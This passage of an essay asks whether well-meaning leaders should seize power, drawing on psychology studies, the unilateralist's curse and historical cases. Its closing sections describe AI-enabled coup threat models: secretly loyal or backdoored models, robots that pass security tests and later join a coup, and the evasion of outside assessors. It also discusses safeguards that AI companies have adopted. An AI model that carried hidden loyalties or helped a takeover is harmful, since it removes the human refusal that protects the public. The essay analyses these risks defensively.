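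Both problems apply to Henrik. He can partly correct for a bias if he knows its direction, for instance by lowering his estimate of how well he would rule. But even an unbiased judge could hardly predict who will be running his inspectorate in thirty years. Doing nothing also has unpredictable results, so uncertainty is not always a reason to hold back. It does, though, favour choices that people can later reverse, unlike Henrik's takeover.

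### How moral people think they are

Psychologists have measured one of the biases that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on thirty traits, ten of them moral. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave a mean rating of 6.10 for their own trustworthiness and 4.30 for the average person's. For prejudice, the mean ratings were 2.12 for themselves and 3.78 for the average person.

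Some of the gap between how people rate their own morals and how they rate a stranger's is reasonable, because we know less about strangers and a cautious person will rate them closer to the middle of the scale. But almost everyone claims to be honest and fair, so one person's high opinion of himself is good evidence that others think as highly of themselves. Tappin and McKay used people's ratings of others to calculate how favourably they should have rated themselves if they had reasoned consistently, and treated any further inflation as irrational. Of the 270 people in the main analysis, 243 (90%) irrationally inflated their ratings of their own moral traits. The figure was 81% for traits such as competence and 50% for sociability.

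The study compared opinions with other opinions, not with behaviour, so it cannot show whether people thought too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Either mistake would make a leader like Henrik more likely to take control, because his argument depends on his being a better guardian of power than the people he would take it from. The participants were not leaders, but there is little reason to expect leaders to be more modest. Tappin and McKay cite earlier research in which even violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding members of the public.

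In 2020, Ethan Zell and colleagues pooled data from more than 950,000 people and confirmed that people generally rate themselves above average. Whether this affects how they behave is less clear. Tappin and McKay, in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, had more than 1,600 people play games for money. Those who felt more superior were no more or less trusting, trustworthy or fair. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* cites an experiment in which criticising someone else made people feel superior, and they then behaved better. So a leader's belief that he is unusually moral is little evidence that he is either better or worse than others.

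### What power does to people

Power might make good people behave better. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) measured moral identity, which is how strongly people see traits such as fairness and compassion as central to who they are. In a survey of 173 working adults, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

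The researchers then had 102 students write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the students together took too many, nobody would win. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however strong their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of the choice and the others less aware of it.

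This is mildly encouraging, but the difference was only two points, among a small number of students who had only remembered having power. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real power over money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers earned, and could enrich themselves by reducing the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more freedom to choose the payments. In another with 240 people, leaders who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but this did not protect them from the effects of power.

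Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used a similar game and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that people with more power behaved less ethically on average, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved more ethically. Neither paper directly repeats the experiment by DeCelles and colleagues, and a strong moral identity may still help. But on this evidence a leader has little reason to assume that his good character will protect him, especially since he would be judging that character himself.

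These studies measure selfishness, and a person can take control unselfishly. A student with a strong moral identity might take only five points, notice that the others are taking too many, and conclude that she ought to manage the pool. The experiments do not measure whether power makes people more likely to reach that conclusion.

Power may also affect how carefully people make decisions. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) describes experiments in which people who felt powerful said they needed less time and information to decide, and were quicker to interrupt someone who disagreed with them. If leaders react the same way, a decisive lead could make Henrik check his forecast less carefully.

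### Ten governments and one bad plan

Even leaders with no bias can cause harm if there are enough of them. Suppose that ten governments could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. All ten want what is best for everyone, but the plan would disrupt the rains that millions of farmers depend on. Each government studies the plan independently and has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With five governments, that chance would be about 23%.

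*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named the problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, so that the person who most overrates the act decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much.

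The same thing can happen over time. If ten presidents in a row inherit a decisive lead, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to use it, there is again a 40% chance that one of them will. Even if the first nine show restraint, the tenth could still take over.

A government that understands the unilateralist's curse should treat other governments' restraint as evidence against acting. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and each government independently judges it correctly 95% of the time. A government that likes the plan can be 95% sure that it is good. If it learns that another government studied the plan and rejected it, the two judgements cancel out and the chance that the plan is good falls to 50%. A second rejection lowers the chance to 5%.

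This reasoning works only if the others have considered the same question and could have acted. Ines can learn nothing from her rivals' inaction, because they are a year behind her and could not take control. She would have to ask them, or someone else who understands AI, whether they agree with her about the danger. The independence of their judgements also matters. If ten governments rely on the same faulty climate model, each additional government adds less risk, but their agreement is also less reassuring.

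*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* suggests they could discuss the plan first, decide as a group, or adopt a norm of deferring to one another.

### The price of never acting alone

A rule against acting alone also prevents good acts that most people fail to recognise as good. Suppose the ten governments consider another plan that would help, but is so unusual that each has only a 30% chance of realising it would help.

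| Approval needed | Chance that the harmful plan goes ahead | Chance that the helpful plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 40% | 97% |
| Any two governments | 9% | 85% |
| At least six governments | About 3 in a million | 5% |

Requiring a majority to agree almost always blocks the harmful plan, but it usually blocks the helpful one too. In this example, requiring one other government to agree prevents most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit, though other numbers would give a different result.

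*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse does less harm than its name suggests, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. Dissidents and inventors have often done good things that most people around them opposed. But most of them were not taking control of anyone. People could ignore a dissident's pamphlet if they disliked it, which they cannot do with a ruler. The harm done by conformity is therefore a better reason to publish without others' agreement than to seize power without it.

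### Two invasions in 1979

In 1979 Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin's murderous regime in Uganda, and Vietnam overthrew the equally murderous Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Neither government had permission from any international body, and it is hard to wish they had waited for it.

Idi Amin had ruled Uganda since a coup in 1971. His soldiers and secret police had killed perhaps 300,000 people, although estimates vary widely. In October 1978 his army invaded north-western Tanzania, killing and looting, and Amin announced that he had annexed the area. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, drove the Ugandans out. The Organisation of African Unity offered to mediate but would not condemn Amin. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles then crossed the border, and in April 1979 they captured Kampala, the capital.

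The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, took power in Cambodia in 1975. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died under its rule from execution, hunger, disease and overwork. It also raided Vietnam, killing more than 3,000 people at the village of Ba Chuc in April 1978. Vietnam invaded Cambodia that December and took Phnom Penh, the capital, on 7 January 1979.

Each government said that it was defending itself while local rebels fought a separate war of liberation. Neither claimed a right to remove a cruel ruler in another country. Their account was at best half true, because the rebels could not have won alone, but self-defence was a serious motive for both. It was probably the main one for Vietnam, which had helped the Khmer Rouge before 1975 and stayed publicly friendly with them until the end of 1977. Vietnam stopped one of the worst mass killings of the century without setting out to do so.

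Before Kampala fell, Tanzania helped Ugandan exiles meet and choose a government to replace Amin's. The new government's own council replaced its president after about two months, and military leaders removed his successor in 1980. That December Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown, returned to the presidency in an election that his opponents considered rigged. When Tanzania's troops left in 1981, Uganda was already sliding into a civil war in which Obote's army killed large numbers of civilians, perhaps as many as Amin had.

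Vietnam installed a government led mostly by Cambodians who had fled the Khmer Rouge, including some of its former officers. Vietnam also put advisers in the ministries and kept well over 100,000 troops in the country for much of the next decade, withdrawing the last of them in 1989. It had a good reason to stay, because the Khmer Rouge had regrouped along the Thai border with Chinese weapons and wanted to return to power. But Cambodians had no way to vote the new government out. Hun Sen became its prime minister in 1985 and held that title until 2023, though he shared it for a few years.

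Tanzania gave up control of Uganda much sooner than Vietnam gave up control of Cambodia, but Ugandans were not clearly better off for it. Vietnam's longer stay helped keep the Khmer Rouge out of power. A leader who promises to leave quickly therefore does not always offer people the better outcome, though they are freer to change it once he has left.

### What the interveners could have known

Nyerere and the Vietnamese leaders were responding to a catastrophe that was already happening, so they did not have to predict one. Refugees had described the killings, and outsiders could compare their accounts. Almost any government was likely to be better than the Khmer Rouge, so Vietnam's leaders could have judged themselves much too kindly and still been right that replacing it would be an improvement.

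They could not have known everything that followed. Libya sent troops to help Amin, and China attacked northern Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it for the invasion. But Nyerere could have foreseen some of Uganda's later troubles. As prime minister in 1966, Obote had suspended the constitution and arrested several of his own ministers. He was Nyerere's friend, though, and had spent his exile in Tanzania, and many Ugandans believed that Nyerere wanted him back in office. If they were right, Nyerere made the kind of mistake Armstrong described, in which a leader uses an army to act on an ordinary, decent impulse to help a friend.

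Other governments' disapproval was weak evidence that the invasions would do harm. Many African leaders feared that a neighbour might use the same excuse against them, and the Cold War shaped much of the reaction to Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. France told the United Nations Security Council that it would be extremely dangerous to let foreigners overthrow a government because it was detestable. A country could agree with France because it worried about what other states would do if the invasion became a precedent, without thinking that Cambodians were better off under the Khmer Rouge.

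Other governments could object to Henrik's takeover for the same reason, but they might also tell him that no plague is coming. If several of them had studied his evidence carefully and reached that conclusion, he would have to take their disagreement much more seriously than Nyerere had to take the Organisation of African Unity's silence. Unlike Nyerere, Henrik has no refugees who could tell him which side is right.

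## What makes moral commitments hold when power is within reach?

Sincere leaders can still misjudge themselves, so a commitment not to take control is most useful if it holds even when they feel sure they should break it. Leaders who could have taken control and chose not to are hard to study because there is no event to examine. Researchers know more about armed groups, radical movements and governments at war, many of which believed in a cause and could have done far more harm than they did.

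### Beliefs that limit violence

Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood (2014), in *Ideology in civil war*, argue that explaining why some armed groups massacre civilians and others hold back requires looking at what the groups believe. Ideology helps commanders by giving recruits with different motives a common purpose. It can also limit what commanders are willing to do, even when a forbidden tactic would help them win.

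In earlier research, Wood found that the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, rarely raped civilians. Yet they massacred villagers, used suicide bombers and forced children to fight. A movement can evidently keep one moral rule strictly while breaking many others, so we cannot infer from its members' scruples which acts they would refuse to commit.

In *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2019) studied how members of jihadist groups, the British extreme right and the British animal liberation movement hold one another back from violence. They found five kinds of restraint. Members may argue that more violence would backfire, or that it would be wrong. They may see themselves as people who don't do such things, or come to see their opponents as people they could talk to. A group's organisation can also make violence less likely.

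Moral arguments were often easy to evade. Some animal liberation activists justified destroying property and intimidating people by citing a higher duty to save animals about to die, much as Henrik cites the plague. The British jihadist group Al-Muhajiroun claimed that Islamic State's declaration of a caliphate gave a violent campaign the religious authority it needed. If a rule allows violence under certain conditions, people who want to use it have a reason to claim that those conditions already exist.

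A sense of identity may hold better, because someone who thinks "we don't do that" may never weigh the arguments for doing it. But a single act can change how a movement's members see themselves. In 1993 an opponent of abortion murdered David Gunn, an American doctor who performed abortions. Busher and colleagues cite a historian's view that the murder broke decisively with the movement's non-violent protests and opened the way to other attacks on doctors. Paul Hill committed his two murders the next year.

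Punishment by fellow members seems to work best on people who depend on them. After an arson attack on a pub endangered bystanders, a group that normally gave money to animal liberation activists facing trial refused to do so, and no similar attack followed. Al-Qaeda's leaders had less success with Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, their commander in Iraq, who had his own fighters and ignored their requests for restraint. The arson case is weak evidence because it is a single incident, and Busher and colleagues set out to classify restraints rather than measure how well they work. Still, someone with a decisive lead would be even harder to restrain than al-Zarqawi, because they would need nobody's money or approval.

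Governments at war allow a more careful comparison. In *Retreating from the Brink* (2012), the political scientist Scott Straus argued that theories of mass violence had neglected crises that could have led to it but did not. A researcher who studies only genocides may conclude that war and ethnic hatred cause them, although many countries have had both without a genocide.

For *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan, where genocides took place, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where they might have but did not. He also built a database of presidents' speeches from 1960 to 2005. Where leaders had long described the nation as belonging to one ethnic or religious group, they were more likely to respond to a serious wartime threat with mass killing. Leaders who valued a nation of several peoples tended to use less violence in the face of similar threats.

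Côte d'Ivoire's first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, praised dialogue and tolerance for three decades. By the time civil war began in 2002, nine years after his death, politicians were stirring up hatred of northerners and immigrants, and some observers feared another Rwanda. Thousands of people died over the following decade, but there was no genocide.

Speeches that leaders gave decades before a crisis are good evidence of what they believed, because nobody wrote them to excuse what happened later. But five countries are a small sample, and beliefs were not the only restraint. Straus (2016) explained in an interview about the book that a government may not control enough territory for a sustained campaign of killing, or may fear that it would ruin the economy. Côte d'Ivoire's economy depended largely on cocoa, which immigrants helped to grow.

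A leader can sincerely value every group in the country and still dominate all of them. Houphouët-Boigny's idea of the nation may have helped protect Ivorians from massacre, but he also ran a one-party state until 1990, in which they could not vote him out.

### Gorbachev in 1989

Soviet leaders sent tanks to crush an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and reforms in Czechoslovakia in 1968. They claimed a duty to defend socialism in any allied country where it was in danger, a claim Western observers called the Brezhnev Doctrine. When the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell one after another in 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, still had several hundred thousand troops in the region, but he did not order them to intervene.

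Savranskaya, in *The Logic of 1989*, found no evidence that anyone at the top of the Soviet government proposed using force in Eastern Europe. She writes that Gorbachev and his fellow reformers considered military intervention abhorrent. She also thinks it would have been "senseless, ineffective and probably political suicide", because it would have ended his reforms at home and his new friendship with the West. In February 1989, party advisers thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to repeat its earlier invasions, "both as a matter of principle and because of unacceptable consequences".

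Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, defend the rival explanation that the Soviet Union was in decline and could no longer afford its old policy. Its economy was stagnating, it spent a much larger share of its income on defence than the United States did, and its isolation from international business was putting it further behind in technology. On this view, Gorbachev's ideas about peace and common values succeeded largely because the Soviet Union needed to cut costs.

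Soviet weakness explains why Gorbachev wanted a cheaper foreign policy. It explains less fully why nobody proposed a crackdown as the alliance fell apart, since declining powers have often fought to keep what they had. China was poorer than the Soviet Union and also wanted Western trade, but its leaders sent the army against protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

But the Chinese leaders were defending their power at home, and Soviet forces also used violence at home under Gorbachev. They killed more than a hundred people in Baku in January 1990, after he had declared a state of emergency there, and fourteen in Vilnius a year later, although he denied ordering that attack. Either he objected more strongly to using force in other countries, or he thought he had more to lose at home. Savranskaya thinks the Soviet Union might have used force in Eastern Europe only if hardliners had overthrown him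 earlier. If so, the economy alone does not explain why he didn't use force there, because another leader might have used it in the same circumstances.

Historians also disagree about when Gorbachev made up his mind. He later said he had told allied leaders in 1985 not to count on Soviet tanks, and Savranskaya largely accepts this. Kramer, in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, says transcripts from the time contradict him. In 1985 Gorbachev was still talking about readiness to "defend socialist gains", a central phrase of the Brezhnev Doctrine, and Kramer finds no clear change until 1988. If Kramer is right, Gorbachev developed his scruples as the empire's problems became obvious, which fits the explanation from weakness. He would also have remembered himself as more principled than he had been, much as Russell remembered his advice as milder than it was.

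Gorbachev backed up his own scruples by ordering a review of Soviet military obligations in January 1989, months before the alliance began to collapse. The treaties with East Germany and Czechoslovakia mentioned defending socialist gains, and earlier Soviet leaders had taken this to cover revolts as well as invasions. In March the foreign and defence ministers and a colleague advised him that the treaties required help only against an attack from outside. Their reinterpretation removed a justification for using force, whereas American officials in 1947 had stretched the word "retaliation" to allow a first strike.

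Gorbachev then persuaded the Politburo (the party's ruling committee) and the Defense Council to agree that the army would not intervene even if the allied governments collapsed. Kramer points out that these were the only people who could have removed him. Once they had shared in the decision, they had no grounds for removing him for keeping to it. They did not tell the allied leaders, for fear of demoralising them.

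Gorbachev also tried to avoid the situation where he would be most tempted to break the commitment. Kramer thinks a large, violent uprising against Soviet control would have put Gorbachev under enormous pressure to invade, so Gorbachev and his advisers encouraged reforms that might prevent one. Since no such uprising happened, we don't know whether the commitment would have survived one.

### When others refuse

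Gorbachev's decision also restrained leaders who did not share his beliefs. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig. Savranskaya writes that the East German leaders, knowing that Soviet troops would not help them, decided against a crackdown like the one in Beijing.

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and announced that they were saving the country from mortal danger. One of them was Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister who had signed the advice about the treaties two years earlier. Crowds gathered to defend the Russian parliament in Moscow, and officers of an elite unit of the KGB, the Soviet security service, refused to storm it. Yazov withdrew the troops on the third day, and the coup collapsed. The plotters may well have believed that they were saving the country, but they could not carry out the coup without people willing to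 attack the parliament.

A leader's conscience protects people only while it lasts. Whatever the leader believes, others can protect people by refusing to cooperate, but only if the leader needs their help. Straus found that genocide requires national leaders to authorise it and local people to identify the victims and often do the killing, so either group can help prevent it by refusing.

Suppose a takeover needs ten officers, each of whom independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. If there is a 50% chance that the leader attempts a takeover, the chance of a successful one is about 5%. If the leader needs no officers and the plan otherwise works, the chance of a successful takeover rises to 50%. To lower it to 5% again, the leader's own restraint would have to reduce the chance of an attempt from 50% to 5%.

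Real officers watch one another and often obey or refuse together, so they may provide less protection than ten officers who decide independently. But even if all ten always made the same choice, there would still be a 20% chance that they refused.

### Coups without helpers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a leader do without officers. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI systems that could control robots and outperform top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design might replace all of them.

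A head of state could insist that military robots obey him, even when his orders conflict with the law. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have them build the next generation with the same loyalty. An army might eventually buy robots that pass its security tests and later take part in a coup. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use millions of copies to plan a takeover, hack military systems or design new weapons. They might not need to control a whole army, since some past coups needed only a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

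Bostrom thought that conspirators have reason to leave the rules alone because their partners might later shut them out. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped. But a leader with machines as helpers may not need human conspirators.

If Forethought is right, far fewer people would be able to stop a takeover by refusing to help, so much more would depend on the leader's own morals. But the experiments on power give little reason to think good character alone is enough.

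Forethought recommends several safeguards for AI companies:

- They should write rules against helping with coups into the documents that set out how their models behave, and have independent groups test whether the models follow them.
- They should check their models, training data and code for secret loyalties.
- Their security should prevent even senior executives from using versions of the models without safeguards.
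- They should share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power.
- They should give several independent groups access to their most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

Governments should require these measures and increase their oversight of AI companies. They should also buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

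These safeguards would mostly make a leader depend on other people again. Sharing powerful AI makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because more groups become able to act alone. Companies would have to weigh this against the danger of leaving the AI with a single group.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while seizing power. But a leader cannot remove all of them alone, and people may not think about taking control until they see a clear opportunity. Today's leaders also have a selfish reason to support the safeguards, because none of them knows who will end up with the most powerful AI. This reason weakens as one of them pulls ahead, so it is important to agree on the rules early, as Gorbachev did with the Politburo.

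### What AI companies have promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power" and said its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This should restrain a leader who believes OpenAI must win, but OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether the other project was careful enough.

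The board of OpenAI's non-profit could enforce the Charter by dismissing the chief executive. Its duty was to the mission and not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back, and three of the four members who had voted against him left the board.

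OpenAI's board had a legal right to remove Altman but could not use it, because the people who did the company's work supported him. Their motives were probably mixed. Many trusted Altman, the board had explained very little, and many expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Refusal to cooperate had stopped a coup in Moscow, but at OpenAI it protected a leader from the board that was supposed to restrain him. Altman was negotiating to get his job back, which is not a coup, and the board did not accuse him of trying to seize power over the public.

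If AI systems did most of OpenAI's work, a threat by the staff to leave would matter less in such a dispute. A board that controlled the computers could dismiss a popular chief executive, but a chief executive who controlled them might be able to ignore both the board and the staff.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but the two boards had almost the same members. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had negotiated conditions and could go to court if OpenAI broke them. OpenAI's chief executive cannot dismiss an attorney general, though a court case might be too slow to stop a takeover.

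Anthropic has tried to teach its AI, Claude, to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic explains that such people have needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a takeover requires. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the powerful to account, and whether the powerful are acting openly.

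Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious if it becomes convinced that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, because someone may have manipulated it. Yudkowsky recommended similar suspicion to humans, though he did not think a well-designed AI would need it.

Claude could enforce this rule against Anthropic's leaders only by refusing to help them, and only if its training had worked. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same decision, so a million copies of Claude may give only one chance of a refusal, compared with perhaps ten from ten officers.

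The constitution covers the models that Anthropic offers for general use, so a specialised model might not follow it. Even if Claude sees serious misconduct by Anthropic, it is supposed to stop helping but not resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because an AI with mistaken values might otherwise resist correction. But a leader who controlled Claude's training could use it to remove Claude's objection to a takeover, unless others at Anthropic refused to help or warned someone outside. Anthropic says it has internal safeguards against misusing its control over Claude, but the public has to rely largely on its word.

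An AI company can also let outside assessors examine its models, and they might notice a hidden loyalty or a missing safeguard that its staff had overlooked or concealed. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can punish the bank, assessors invited by the company can do little more than report what they find and hope that governments, customers or employees act on it. A leader preparing to take control could send them away, which would at least alert people outside, or could do the work in a part of the company they weren't allowed to see.
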